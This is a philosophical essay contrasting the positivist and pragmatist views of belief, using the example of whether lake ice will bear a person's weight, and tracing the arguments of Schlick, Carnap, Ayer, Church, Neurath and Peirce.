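# Positivism and pragmatism about belief: does a belief describe the world, or a believer's working relation to it?

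## The question and the words it is asked in

Positivism and pragmatism are philosophical traditions whose followers disagree, among other things, about what it is to believe something. An ordinary belief is enough to show the disagreement. Someone on the shore of a frozen lake believes that the ice will bear a person's weight.

A philosopher on the positivist side takes this belief to describe the lake. The description is right or wrong whatever the person on the shore plans or does next. Anyone can check it by drilling a hole and measuring the thickness, or by loading the ice with sandbags up to the weight of an adult. A surveyor with no wish to cross could hold the same belief and check it in the same way.

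For a pragmatist, someone who believes that the ice will hold is ready to walk across it when they want to get to the other side, lets the children skate on it, and is surprised if it cracks. If someone says the ice is perfectly safe but refuses to step on it, even though a friend is waiting on the far shore and nothing else prevents them from crossing, the pragmatist will doubt that they believe what they said. Likewise, a surveyor who believes the ice is sound is ready to sign the notice that opens the lake to skaters.

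Both sides accept that people test ice and walk on it. They disagree about which of these facts is needed to explain what the belief is.

### The basic terms

Positivists and pragmatists both use "belief" to mean a state in which someone or something takes the world to be a certain way. The definition leaves open what that state consists in, because the two sides disagree about it.

The content of the belief is what the believer takes to be true, in this case that the ice will bear a person's weight. Two people can share this content even if one is nearly certain and the other only just persuaded, or if one has drilled the ice and the other has taken a neighbour's word for it.

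Truth as correspondence means that a belief agrees with a state of affairs independent of it. On this account, the belief about the ice is true if the ice would hold, even if it melts before anyone tries it.

The functional role of a mental state consists of what causes it and which inferences and actions it leads to. A week of hard frost and the sight of other skaters might cause the belief about the ice. The believer will infer from it that the ice will also hold a dog and, if they want to reach the far shore, will start walking.

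An ontology is the set of things and properties that a theory or a mind uses to divide up the world. Three people looking at the same frozen lake can use different ontologies. A skater may need only two kinds of ice, safe and unsafe, while an engineer works with thickness, temperature and load, and a physicist with water molecules in a lattice.

An observer is whoever or whatever gathers the evidence and holds the belief. In the example, it is the person on the shore. The content of the belief also reflects the observer, since "will bear a person's weight" is a way of sorting ice that matters to creatures who weigh about as much as people do and want to walk on lakes. How much importance to give this is one of the harder points in the dispute.

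### Names and dates

The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave positivism its name in the first half of the nineteenth century. The physicist Ernst Mach brought it into physics and took up a chair of philosophy in Vienna in 1895. Moritz Schlick, who had also trained as a physicist, came to Vienna in 1922. The Vienna Circle, the group that gathered around him, issued its manifesto in 1929, and its version of positivism is called logical positivism. Pragmatism began in the United States in the 1870s with Charles Sanders Peirce. William James first used the word in print in 1898, crediting Peirce, and John Dewey was the third founder.

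Both names cover a range of views. Arthur Lovejoy published "The Thirteen Pragmatisms" in 1908, and many writers since have doubted that the movement is unified, though Stump, in *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, finds clear common elements in Peirce, James and Dewey. According to the entry *Vienna Circle* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent scholars have recovered sharply different positions behind what used to look like a single doctrine.

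### Two views called positivism

Variety within a school is a minor nuisance. A larger one is that writers now use the word "positivism" for two views that conflict.

One of them is the Vienna Circle's. In its manifesto, *The Scientific Conception of the World*, Carnap, Hahn and Neurath (1929) wrote that science has no "depths" and that "there is surface everywhere". They declared man the measure of all things and sided with the Sophists against the Platonists. For them, a factual statement had meaning if one could trace it back to simple statements about what experience gives. The statement about the ice passes easily, since drilling and loading bear on it. Suppose someone adds that the lake as it is in itself lies behind everything drillers and skaters will ever experience, and that our beliefs are true when they copy *that*. Carnap and his co-authors would have asked what this meant rather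 than calling it false. If no possible experience had any bearing on the answer, they would have classed it as metaphysics, which they thought expresses a mood and would do better as lyric poetry or music. They had learned some of this from Mach, who fought against the thing-in-itself and was so suspicious of the unobservable that he opposed atomic theory. They admitted that the development of science had not borne him out on atoms.

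The other use is recent and comes from discussions of rationality and artificial intelligence. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who came to the theory of knowledge through research on AI safety, wrote *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026), a book on why knowledge of the truth is never certain. In an online exchange about a draft of the book, a reader asked what Worley meant by "positivism". Worley described it as a class of theories of truth on which logic and observation together can lead to the discovery of a universal ontology. "Universal" here means the same for everyone, and independent of any observer and of what that observer cares about. A clearer name for this view is observer-independent realism. Applied to the lake, it implies that there is one correct list of what is there, and that people who reason and observe carefully will arrive at it whether they came to skate, fish or measure.

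Worley's definition has two parts, "the same for everyone" and "independent of any observer". The first fits the Vienna Circle's aims. Carnap and colleagues wanted a unified science, a neutral system of formulae and a total system of concepts, and they emphasized what different people can grasp in common. They thought differences of opinion could eventually give way to agreement, and they demanded that agreement. But investigators would build this shared system out of their experience. The second part, taken as a claim about an inventory of things that existed before anyone looked, sounds like the kind of depth the Circle had just rejected.

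The inventory may also not be unique. In the *Introduction* to a volume that translates an exchange between Schlick and the physicist Max Planck, Shaffer writes that Schlick regarded systems of concepts as conventions and allowed that several might fit the same observations equally well. Someone who holds this view does not expect logic and observation to single out one ontology.

The exchange between Planck and Schlick is the best historical evidence that positivism differs from realism, the belief in a reality independent of observers. Planck, who had directed Schlick's doctorate in 1904, attacked positivism as a realist in a lecture of November 1930, which he published the next year. Schlick replied in 1932. On Shaffer's account, Planck held that empirical science must presuppose a real world or become purely subjective. He also held that our perceptions may not resemble the things that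 cause them, but that careful inquiry can discover the relations among those things. Schlick's mature position, as Shaffer reads it, was that the question of realism against anti-realism has no meaning.

This needs two qualifications. Schlick accepted that the lake is there when nobody is looking, because people can check that in the usual ways. He objected only to a further question that no check could help answer. Planck believed in one reality, but he is a poor example of observer-independent realism in Worley's full sense, because he did not think that observation determines one way of dividing that reality up. He too thought that scientists choose their conceptual frameworks by convention, with an eye to practical results.

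Hans Reichenbach, who led the Vienna Circle's sister group in Berlin, did not share Schlick's attitude either. He was a realist about science by 1938, when he published *Experience and Prediction*. The philosopher of education Walter Feinberg, in *Critical Pragmatist and the Reconnection of Science and Values in Educational Research*, notes that positivists have disagreed over whether scientific claims mirror reality or only record information and describe the patterns in it.

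So the slogan "beliefs describe reality" fits observer-independent realism better than it fits logical positivism. A member of the Circle could accept it for a belief about the ice, but only if it meant that the belief describes what drilling, loading and walking would show. If "reality" meant something beyond that, they would be suspicious of the slogan itself.

An odd result of the double usage is that Worley, who argues against positivism, is in one respect close to the Vienna Circle. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* criticizes a picture popular among online writers on rationality, in which a belief is a map, the world is the territory, and a belief is true when the map matches the territory. Worley objects that anyone who defines truth this way has to assume a territory before having any means of telling what is true. The territory is therefore a metaphysical assumption,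 whether one imagines it as matter or as pure form. Worley would drop it and call beliefs true to the extent that they predict what we experience, which is in the spirit of Mach. The belief about the ice is then true to the extent that people who rely on it stay dry. Worley differs from the Vienna Circle at a later step, by claiming in *The Origin of Uncertainty* that truth rests on usefulness and therefore on what people care about.

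### Three questions about one belief

Planck and Schlick were arguing about reality and meaning, and neither said much about what goes on in the person on the shore. There are three separate questions about that person's belief about the ice. The first is what the belief *is*, perhaps an inner description or a readiness to walk. The second is what makes it *meaningful*, so that it has a definite content. The third is what makes it *true*. Much confusion in this area comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

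A view about what belief is does not settle what truth is. Someone can consistently think that believing the ice will hold just is being ready to walk on it, and also that truth is correspondence. The belief is then a fact about the walker, but its truth depends on whether the ice would hold. Such a person is a pragmatist about belief and a traditional realist about truth. Someone else can think that beliefs are sentences stored in the head, and that calling one of them true is a way of saying that it has proved reliable.

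The founders of pragmatism also gave mixed answers. Peirce explained an idea's meaning by its conceivable practical effects, but he insisted that truth does not change, which he thought the other pragmatists denied. Dewey was less interested in a final truth. Feinberg describes what a pragmatist calls a true claim as a "warranted assertion", one that has passed rigorous tests but that a later test may overturn.

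The two traditions held similar views about meaning. In *Experience and Meaning*, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1934) surveyed the sources of the demand that a meaningful statement make some difference to experience. His list included the pragmatists' practical test and, "last and most particularly", the logical positivism of Vienna. Carnap and colleagues had already counted James, "in a certain sense", among their allies. The traditions disagreed about values. A strict logical positivist treated "it is wrong to let children out on thin ice" as an expression of feeling rather than a factual statement. Dewey, as Feinberg reports, answered that even a child's cry has meaning and demands a response, and that people can inquire into what is valuable as they inquire into anything else.

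The separation matters most when someone moves from one question to another without acknowledging it. One might reason that beliefs are rules for action, that which actions make sense depends on what a person wants, and that what is true therefore depends on what a person wants. The first premise is about what beliefs are and the conclusion is about truth, and nothing in between connects them. Wanting badly to reach the far shore of a frozen lake can settle whether someone steps onto the ice, and probably whether they form an opinion about it at all, but it has no effect on how thick the ice is. Worley's own argument has more steps and needs a longer answer, but a critic who writes under the name TAG identifies the same problem in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*. TAG argues that it is hard to show that truth depends on what we care about to anyone who keeps truth and usefulness apart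 as concepts and thinks of truth as correspondence.

Realists can make the opposite mistake by inferring that, because the ice's strength does not depend on who is looking, a belief about it must be a kind of inner picture, and walking on the ice merely a consequence of it. The ice's strength bears on whether the believer is right, but it leaves open whether the belief is a picture, a habit or something else.

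## The positivist case: a belief is a description that observation can check

The positivists wrote mostly about statements, such as "the ice will bear a person's weight", and said little about whether a belief is a picture in the head. They asked what someone would have to experience for a statement to count as right or wrong, and their view of belief follows from their answer. Someone who believes that the ice will hold accepts a statement about the lake. The content of that belief is whatever observation could confirm or refute, and it does not include the believer's reasons for wanting to cross.

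### Laws and summaries

In lectures he published between 1830 and 1842, Auguste Comte divided the history of thought into three stages. People first explained events by gods, then by abstract powers and essences. In the last, or "positive", stage, they look for laws instead of hidden causes. By laws, Comte meant constant relations among phenomena. His model was Newton's law of gravitation, which connects the fall of a stone with the orbit of the moon. He left the question of what attraction is in itself to theologians and metaphysicians.

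Comte also ruled out the question of what the stars are made of, since he could think of no way to find out. Two years after his death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from lines in the spectrum of light, and astronomers applied the method to starlight. In *Logical Empiricism*, Feigl (1943), a member of the Vienna Circle who had emigrated to the United States, argued that Comte's obstacle was technical. It affected whether the inquiry was worth starting in 1835, but the question had always made sense. Later positivists therefore asked only whether an observation was possible in principle.

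In *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), Ernst Mach described science as a way of saving effort. The amount light bends when it enters water depends on the angle at which it enters, and nobody could memorize every case. A physicist instead remembers one number for water, about 1.33, and the rule that the sine of the angle outside divided by the sine of the angle inside always equals that number. Mach considered this law a compact summary from which anyone can recover the separate cases. He did not think that nature contained a law of refraction in addition to those cases.

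### What a statement means

The Vienna Circle turned this policy for science into a claim about meaning. The Circle announced the programme in its 1929 manifesto, and Schlick gave the argument in his reply to Planck, *Positivismus und Realismus* (1932; English translation in A. J. Ayer's anthology *Logical Positivism*, 1959). Schlick held that to know what a statement means is to know the conditions under which it would be true, and that we can point those conditions out only in experience, which he called "the given". He concluded that a statement has a meaning only if its being true or false makes a difference that someone could detect.

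When Schlick wrote, nobody had seen the far side of the moon. The statement that it has a mountain 3,000 metres high still made sense, because anyone could describe what a visitor would see there. Schlick thought it would make sense even if scientists became certain that no one would ever make the trip. He contrasted this with the claim that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outward effect. Anyone who makes this claim has to admit that nothing would be different without the nucleus. Schlick thought the right response was "I do not understand you", because the person had failed to communicate anything.

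Schlick's best evidence came from physics. Einstein had asked how anyone would establish that two distant events happen at the same time. When physicists described a procedure for this, they gave the whole meaning of "simultaneous" for distant events, and observers in relative motion who followed the procedure would get different results. Nobody can disprove a philosopher's claim that an absolute simultaneity lies behind the measured kind, but Schlick noted that most physicists considered the claim meaningless.

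Schlick thought that a statement about a physical thing amounts to an endless series of conditionals of the form "under conditions *x*, data *y* will occur", rather than a report of a single sensation. For a belief about the ice on a lake, these might include that if someone drills near the jetty, the ruler will show so many centimetres, and that if someone stacks sandbags there, no crack will appear. Nobody can finish checking such a series. Statements about physical things also cover what nobody is observing. Schlick reasoned that the castle in the park was there last night because nobody could have built it since this morning.

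Schlick applied the same reasoning to other people's minds. Suppose two people look at a piece of green paper, and both find it yellower than the carpet and bluer than the billiard cloth. If their experiences fall into the same order, they will agree in every judgement, so no test could show whether one of them is having the experience that the other has when looking at something red. For Schlick, "they have the same experience" can only mean that their reactions agree. By the same argument, "she believes the ice will hold" can only mean something that would show in what she says and does. To decide whether someone has a belief, a positivist of this kind looks for the same evidence as a pragmatist. They still differ about the belief's content, which the positivist takes from tests of whether the ice will hold.

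### A world described by its order

If what people can share is the order of their experiences, we might be able to describe the whole world by its order. Carnap attempted this in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928). In *Coming to America*, Verhaegh traces the project to a 1922 manuscript, in which Carnap wanted to start from the "original chaos" of experience and reconstruct our knowledge of the external world as a unified system.

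Carnap started with one person's total experiences, moment by moment, and a single relation between them, remembered similarity. Using only these and logic, he defined classes of similar experiences, then qualities such as colours, then positions in the visual field. He went on to physical things, other people's minds, and finally cultural objects such as customs and states. He worked out the lower levels in detail and only sketched the upper ones.

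Carnap proposed to build science from one person's private experience, but he thought the finished description would contain nothing that only that person could understand. He explained the idea with a railway map with all the names removed. A traveller can still identify many of the stations by counting the lines that meet at each one and looking at its neighbours. In the same way, he thought, science can pick out every object by its place in a network of relations, so nobody has to convey to anyone else what red looks like.

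### The verification principle, strong and weak

Philosophers call the Circle's claim about meaning the verification principle. It applies to statements of fact. Statements of logic and mathematics are "analytic", or true because of what their words or symbols mean, and need no support from observation. To apply the principle to any other statement, one has to know how closely the statement must be connected with observation. Ayer made the most influential attempt to answer this in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936, revised 1946).

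Strong verification requires that observations could establish the statement conclusively. This excludes every law of nature, because a law covers an unlimited number of cases and people make only finitely many observations. Some positivists accepted this and called laws an important kind of nonsense, a description Ayer dismissed as a hedge. He listed Schlick among the supporters of conclusive verification, which is a little unfair, since Schlick had written in the same essay that nobody can ever show a statement about a physical object to be absolutely true.

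One could instead require that observations could conclusively *refute* the statement. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, points out that this excludes "there is at least one red swan", since no number of white and black swans rules out a red one somewhere else. Accepting statements that can be either conclusively verified or conclusively refuted still excludes too much. To verify "for every sheet of ice, there is a load that will break it", we would have to test every sheet, and to refute it we would have to find a sheet that survives every load. Both tasks are endless, yet any engineer understands the statement. Ayer also doubted that refutation is ever conclusive. If a sandbag goes through ice that should have held it, the ice may be weak, or someone may have misread the scales.

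He therefore settled for weak verification, which requires only that some possible observation be relevant to whether the statement is true. To make "relevant" precise, he proposed that a statement is factual if we can deduce an observation from it together with other premises, but not from those premises alone. The belief that the ice will bear a person's weight passes this test because, if we add that a sandbag weighs as much as a person and is lying on the ice, we can deduce that the sandbag will stay up.

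But every other statement passes Ayer's criterion as well. His stock example of nonsense was "the Absolute is lazy", a parody of idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley, who used "the Absolute" for reality as a single whole. Add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", and "this is white" follows, though it does not follow from the added premise alone. Isaiah Berlin had raised this objection, and Ayer conceded in 1946 that his criterion counted any statement as meaningful.

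The trouble came from allowing any premise to be added, so the revised version restricts the premises. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, together with one or more observation statements, it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone, provided that each premise is analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. Ayer allowed analytic premises to accommodate theories about things like electrons, because such premises can serve as a dictionary that connects theoretical terms with observable ones. A statement that is not analytic has factual meaning if and only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable.

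### Church's proof

Three years later the American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in a review of *Language, Truth and Logic*, showed that the new version fails too. His proof needs only three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Let *p* be "the ice is white", *q* "the sky is clear" and *r* "the drill is wet". Let S be any statement at all, for instance "the Absolute is lazy". Now form the compound statement D:

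D = (not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-S)

In words, either the ice is not white and the sky is clear, or the drill is wet and the Absolute is not lazy.

D is directly verifiable because, together with the observation *p*, that the ice is white, it entails *r*, that the drill is wet, which *p* alone does not entail. If *p* is true, the left half of D is false, so the right half, which includes *r*, must be true.

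If the Absolute is lazy (S), the right half of D is false, so the left half, which includes *q*, must be true. S and D together therefore entail that the sky is clear. D is a permitted premise because it is directly verifiable. If D alone does not entail *q*, then S meets the definition of indirect verifiability, and "the Absolute is lazy" has factual meaning.

The remaining possibility is that D alone entails *q*. An either-or statement entails something only if each of its halves does, so the right half, "*r* and not-S", must entail *q*. Then not-S together with the observation *r* entails the observation *q*, which by hypothesis *r* alone does not entail. That makes not-S directly verifiable, so "the Absolute is not lazy" has factual meaning.

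So for any statement, either it or its denial passes. The criterion therefore fails, since Ayer wanted to exclude both a metaphysical statement and its denial. Carl Hempel, from Reichenbach's Berlin group, had a simpler objection. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes because it entails "this is red", even though its second half is nonsense.

Others tried further repairs, but Hempel came to think that the search itself was a mistake. Lu, in *Handout of Hempel's "Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance"*, describes Hempel's target as the dogma that a clear line separates cognitively significant statements from the rest. Hempel thought that significance comes in degrees and belongs to whole systems of statements, which range from those closely connected to possible observations to those with hardly any connection.

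Church's and Hempel's arguments defeat a formal definition, but they do not show that the hidden nucleus in the electron was a real hypothesis. One can still ask its advocate what difference it would make. But the positivists never found the rule they wanted, which would sort any statement by its logical form without anyone having to judge the particular case.

### From verification to confirmation

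Well before this, in *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) had granted that critics of the Circle, including Lewis, were right in several respects, and had replaced conclusive verification with gradual confirmation. On his account, a law gains support as more of its instances are confirmed, but it never becomes certain.

Carnap argued that ordinary particular statements are no different. One can test "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" by looking at the paper, feeling it, or sending it to a chemist. Each test checks a prediction that follows from the statement, and the number of such predictions is unlimited. People stop testing when they are sure enough for practical purposes, and Carnap accepted that this involves a decision the evidence does not dictate. But the evidence itself is not a matter of decision, and in simple cases it is so strong that little is left to decide.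 He noted that this view brought the Circle close to pragmatism as Lewis understood it, since both now treated every factual statement as a hypothesis.

The change rescued the laws of nature, but Carnap and Hempel still had to explain what confirmation is. In 1945 Hempel pointed out a puzzle. A black raven seems to confirm "all ravens are black". That statement is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", which a white shoe seems to confirm. So either a white shoe is evidence that all ravens are black, or logically equivalent statements can differ in what confirms them. Hempel accepted the white shoe as evidence, and argued that this looks absurd only because we already know so much about shoes and ravens. Carnap spent years on a logic that would assign numbers to degrees of confirmation. In the system he published in 1950, a universal law about infinitely many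 things had a degree of confirmation of zero, however many instances had turned out right. He replied that engineers rely on a law holding in the next instance, not in every instance, and that his system could give the next instance a high value. This is a reasonable answer for someone predicting the next case, but most physicists mean something else when they call a law well supported.

### Whose observation?

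All these versions take observation statements for granted. The Circle called the basic reports on which science rests "protocol sentences", after laboratory records. In the early 1930s, its members disagreed about what these reports are like.

Schlick wrote in *Über das Fundament der Erkenntnis* (1934) that protocol sentences were originally supposed to "express the facts with absolute simplicity", before anyone had shaped or added to them. He wanted to keep something with that kind of certainty, and proposed momentary affirmations of the form "here now blue". He thought that a person who affirms this while looking at a patch of blue cannot be wrong about it. But once the person has written the words down, "here" and "now" no longer pick out the same experience, and the written sentence is an ordinary hypothesis about what somebody once saw. Ayer reached a similar view in 1946. He wrote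 that a bare record of present experience is safe from error because it makes no claim that any further fact could refute, and that for the same reason it gives nobody any information.

Otto Neurath, a sociologist in the Circle, rejected private certainties. His protocol sentences name the observer. In his example, slightly shortened, Otto reports at 3:17 that at 3:16 he told himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room which Otto perceived. The sentence is about a person, a time and a table, and anyone can question it, for instance by suggesting that Otto was dreaming. If a protocol conflicts with the rest of what scientists accept, they may revise the rest or discard the protocol. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dock.

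Schlick objected that this leaves only agreement among statements as a test of truth, so a sufficiently consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. Neurath could answer that scientists start from the protocols people actually produce, and nobody produces protocols reporting dragons. This fairly describes how science works, but it makes the test of truth depend heavily on who actually reported what.

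Carnap moved between the two. He first treated protocols as reports that need no checking themselves. By the end of 1932 he held that investigators may stop testing at any concrete statement about physical things that they all accept, and may test it further if someone doubts it. He still agreed with Schlick on one point, writing in 1936 that whoever tests a statement has to rely in the end on their own observations, because they learn of other people's results only by hearing or reading them.

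The dispute concerned the role of the observer as much as the certainty of reports. Schlick and the *Aufbau* suggest that observers are interchangeable. Each person tests beliefs against their own experience but communicates only the order of that experience, which anyone else with normal senses could have supplied. Neurath treats the observer as a particular person who appears in the report and whose reliability must also be investigated.

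One of Schlick's examples fits Neurath's picture better. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint spark. An American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed an essential prism from the apparatus in the dark, and the experimenters went on reporting the effect. Schlick noted that others could refute Blondlot because he had claimed more than just having certain visual sensations. But they did it by treating the people at the apparatus as part of the experiment. Observers are interchangeable only after someone has checked that replacing them makes no difference. Other scientists still accepted that Blondlot had reported a brighter spark, but they rejected his claim that the rays existed.

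### What speaks for the view

The positivists offered their principle mainly as a way of ending arguments that had gone on too long. Ayer imagined a dispute over whether Goya painted a certain picture. Experts compare it with his known works, look for signs of forgery and search the archives. They may still disagree, but they know what would settle the matter. Then two of them, who have studied philosophy, argue about whether the picture is a material thing or a set of ideas in someone's mind. They agree about every brushstroke and document, so Ayer concluded that they had no factual question left. This explains why the argument about Goya can end while the other one continues for centuries, though some may find Ayer's conclusion too quick.

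A second advantage of the positivist view is that it explains how one person can use another's belief. Suppose a surveyor reports that the ice near the jetty is twelve centimetres thick. A skater can use the report to decide to go out, and a van driver can use it to decide to stay on the road, although the surveyor had neither of them in mind. If the content of the belief depended on what the surveyor meant to do, it would be hard to see how two strangers with opposite plans could both use it. This seems to be the strongest argument for positivism, and a pragmatist has to account for it.

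The view also protects against claims that only sound informative. Feigl argued that if we cannot conceive of anything that would count for or against an assertion, we cannot tell its being true from its being false, and so we do not know what we are talking about. We can ask what would count for or against a claim without the formal criterion that Church refuted, but we have to examine claims one at a time. Ayer acknowledged this in 1946, when he wrote that getting rid of metaphysics would take detailed analyses of particular metaphysical arguments.

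### Does the principle pass its own test?

The best-known objection is that the principle seems to be meaningless by its own standard. "A factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth" does not look like a truth of logic, and it is not clear which observation would confirm it.

Schlick replied that the principle describes what anyone must do before putting forward a theory, and so is not itself a theory. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the principle. Ayer called it a definition, though not an arbitrary one, since he thought it captured the sense in which people understand scientific and everyday statements. He admitted that a metaphysician would probably not accept it.

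Carnap gave the clearest answer. He thought it better to express empiricism as "a proposal or requirement" about the language of science than as an assertion. Proposals are neither true nor false, so they cannot fail a test for factual truth. He set out four versions. The strictest admits only statements that one could confirm as fully as a report about an observable thing, by a known method, so it excludes laws of nature. The most liberal, which he preferred, requires only that some possible observation would confirm the statement to some degree. He had no theoretical objection to the stricter versions but found them inconvenient for science.

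This answers the charge of self-refutation, but it weakens the case against metaphysics. Carnap can no longer say that a metaphysician is talking nonsense in some absolute sense, only that the metaphysician declines to speak the language empiricists recommend. If someone asks why they should speak it, Carnap has to point to its advantages for people who want to do science, which is the kind of reason a pragmatist would give.

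## The pragmatist case: a belief is a rule for action

In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued that belief has no meaning apart from action. Someone who says the ice will hold, and who has a reason to cross, shows that they believe it by setting out. They may also picture solid ice or feel confident, but for Bain these are at most signs of the belief. His idea reached the pragmatists through the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group that met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the early 1870s. Peirce recalled decades later that Nicholas St. John Green, a lawyer in the club, kept urging the other members to accept Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Peirce thought pragmatism was hardly more than a corollary of this definition.

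### Doubt and habit

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), began with how believing and doubting differ, both in how they feel and in practice. His example was the Assassins, who went to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would earn them everlasting happiness. If they had doubted it, they would not have gone. A belief disposes the believer to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, even if it prompts no immediate action. Doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. Peirce called this struggle inquiry, and he thought it stops as soon as the doubt does.

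The doubt can be trivial or even feigned. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce described a passenger on a horse-drawn tram who hesitates over whether to pay with a nickel or five coppers. He also described someone bored in a railway station who compares routes posted on the wall that they never expect to take, and ends up decided about how they would travel if they had to. Peirce counted this as reaching a belief. In the same way, the surveyor who has no wish to cross the lake can believe that the ice is sound, because the habit concerns what the surveyor would do.

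Peirce told beliefs apart by the actions they would lead to. He held that two people who would act alike in all possible circumstances have the same belief, even if they picture it or word it differently, just as a tune stays the same in another key. In 1878 he still listed being aware of a belief among its properties, but in *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) he described belief as a lasting, mostly unconscious habit of mind.

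A single action does not reveal a belief, because it also depends on what the person wants. Someone who walks onto the ice may believe it will hold, or may believe it will break and want to drown. Peirce's later wording of his principle allows for this by referring to conduct under all possible circumstances and desires. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to separate belief from desire.

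### Four ways to settle an opinion

If inquiry aims only to end doubt, people could choose any answer they like and repeat it until they believe it. Peirce called this the method of tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce did not think he could call people who use this method irrational, since they do not propose to be rational. But they will meet people who think differently, and at some point it will occur to them that those people's opinions are as good as their own.

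A church or state can settle an opinion for everyone by teaching it, censoring the alternatives and, if necessary, killing those who disagree. Peirce thought this method of authority much more successful than tenacity, and perhaps the best available for most people. But no institution can rule on every question. Some people will also notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed something else, and that they themselves hold their creed only because of where they were born.

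In the *a priori* method, people discuss matters freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler once preferred to fit the spheres around the regular solids. Neither relied on observation to settle the question, so Peirce compared the method to the development of taste, which follows fashion.

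All these methods fail when a believer discovers that something other than the facts produced the belief. Peirce therefore wanted a method in which the cause of our beliefs is "nothing human" but something that our thinking can't affect. He found this method in science. Scientists assume that real things exist independently of anyone's opinion and affect our senses according to regular laws. If they are right, anyone with enough experience who reasoned enough about it would reach the same conclusion. Peirce added that science is the only one of the four methods that people can apply wrongly. If a state adopts the method of authority, whatever it thinks necessary to suppress heresy is correct by that method. A chemist, however, can follow a rule of reasoning that later investigation shows to be bad.

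This is doubtful as psychology. Plenty of people live comfortably among neighbours who disagree with them, and Peirce admitted that some organized faiths had lasted for ages. His argument works best for people who stop believing something when they learn that it did not come from the facts, but such people already want their beliefs to conform to something independent. A realist can fairly complain that Peirce denied that inquirers seek truth over and above settled opinion, then reintroduced truth in his account of what unsettles them. Peirce might not have minded this complaint, because he thought that anyone bothered by two conflicting propositions has already vaguely conceded that there is one thing to which a proposition should conform.

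### The pragmatic maxim

Peirce presented his 1878 paper as advice on how to think clearly. Logicians had recognized two grades of clarity, being familiar with an idea and being able to define it, and Peirce added a third. To reach it, we should consider what effects the object of a concept would have that might conceivably matter in practice. Our conception of those effects is our whole conception of the object. Philosophers call this rule the pragmatic maxim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates it with vinegar. Most people can recognize vinegar, and some can define it as dilute acetic acid. The maxim adds conditionals, such as that if someone dips litmus paper in vinegar, the paper will turn red.

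Peirce used the maxim to get rid of mysteries. One was the claim, in a book on mechanics, that we understand the effects of force but not what force itself is. He called this a contradiction, because someone who knows all the effects of force has nothing left to know about it. He also applied the maxim to the Catholic doctrine that consecrated wine is literally blood. He called it "senseless jargon" to say that something has every sensible property of wine but is really blood. He argued that Catholics and Protestants only imagine that they disagree if they expect the same sensible effects, in this life and the next. Schlick treated the undetectable nucleus inside the electron in much the same way.

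Schlick asked what someone would observe if a statement were true, whereas Peirce asked for effects that could affect what someone does. Peirce thought both questions led to the same list of effects. He held in 1905 that the experimental results a proposition predicts make up its entire bearing on conduct.

Peirce also had an answer to the strongest argument for positivism, that a skater and a van driver with opposite plans can both use the surveyor's report. He wrote that the meaning of a proposition is the form in which it applies to conduct in every situation and for every purpose. The report that the ice is twelve centimetres thick therefore offers guidance to skaters, drivers and anglers, and the surveyor's own plans matter no more to its meaning than anyone else's. This is a good answer, but it concedes a lot to positivism, because content that serves every purpose equally is hard to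 distinguish from a description that does not depend on any purpose. A positivist may feel that Peirce has reached the positivist view indirectly.

Statements about the past are harder for this view to handle. Peirce placed meaning in the future because we can control only future conduct. "John F. Kennedy was assassinated" then becomes a set of predictions about what people will find if they consult newspapers, films and witnesses. This looks more serious than the harmless quirk described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since a thorough enough forger could make all the predictions come true for an event that never happened. To rule this out, Peirce would have to include what a bystander in Dallas *would* have seen, but in 1878 he did not think there were facts about what would have happened.

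### The diamond that nobody scratched

In the 1878 paper, Peirce explained that calling a thing "hard" means that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. He said it would not be false to call this diamond soft. One could even say that all hard bodies are soft until something touches them and that they harden as the pressure increases, which would be clumsy but would not misstate any fact. He thought that questions about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose were questions about how to arrange the facts.

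By the same reasoning, if the ice melts before anyone steps on it, there is no fact about whether it would have held. Most people will find this hard to accept. It also fits badly with the rest of the paper, where Peirce identified a habit by what it might lead someone to do, even in very improbable circumstances. He therefore allowed a person, but not a diamond, to have a disposition that is never tested.

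According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce came to accept around 1896 or 1897 that possibilities, or "would-bes", are real. He replaced conditionals about what *will* happen with conditionals about what *would* happen. The conditional "If someone were to rub this stone with most materials, they would not scratch it" can be true of a stone that nobody ever rubs.

Peirce returned to the untested diamond in *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905). He had called its hardness merely a question of words, and he now found an "abominable falsehood" in the word "merely". To classify a stone as a diamond is to say that it is crystallized carbon, and the hardness of other diamonds goes with that structure. He thought it would be absurd if this one had failed to be hard just because it was never tested with a piece of corundum. He also asked whether it would have been wise to rely on a plan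 that depended on the diamond's resisting a scratch.

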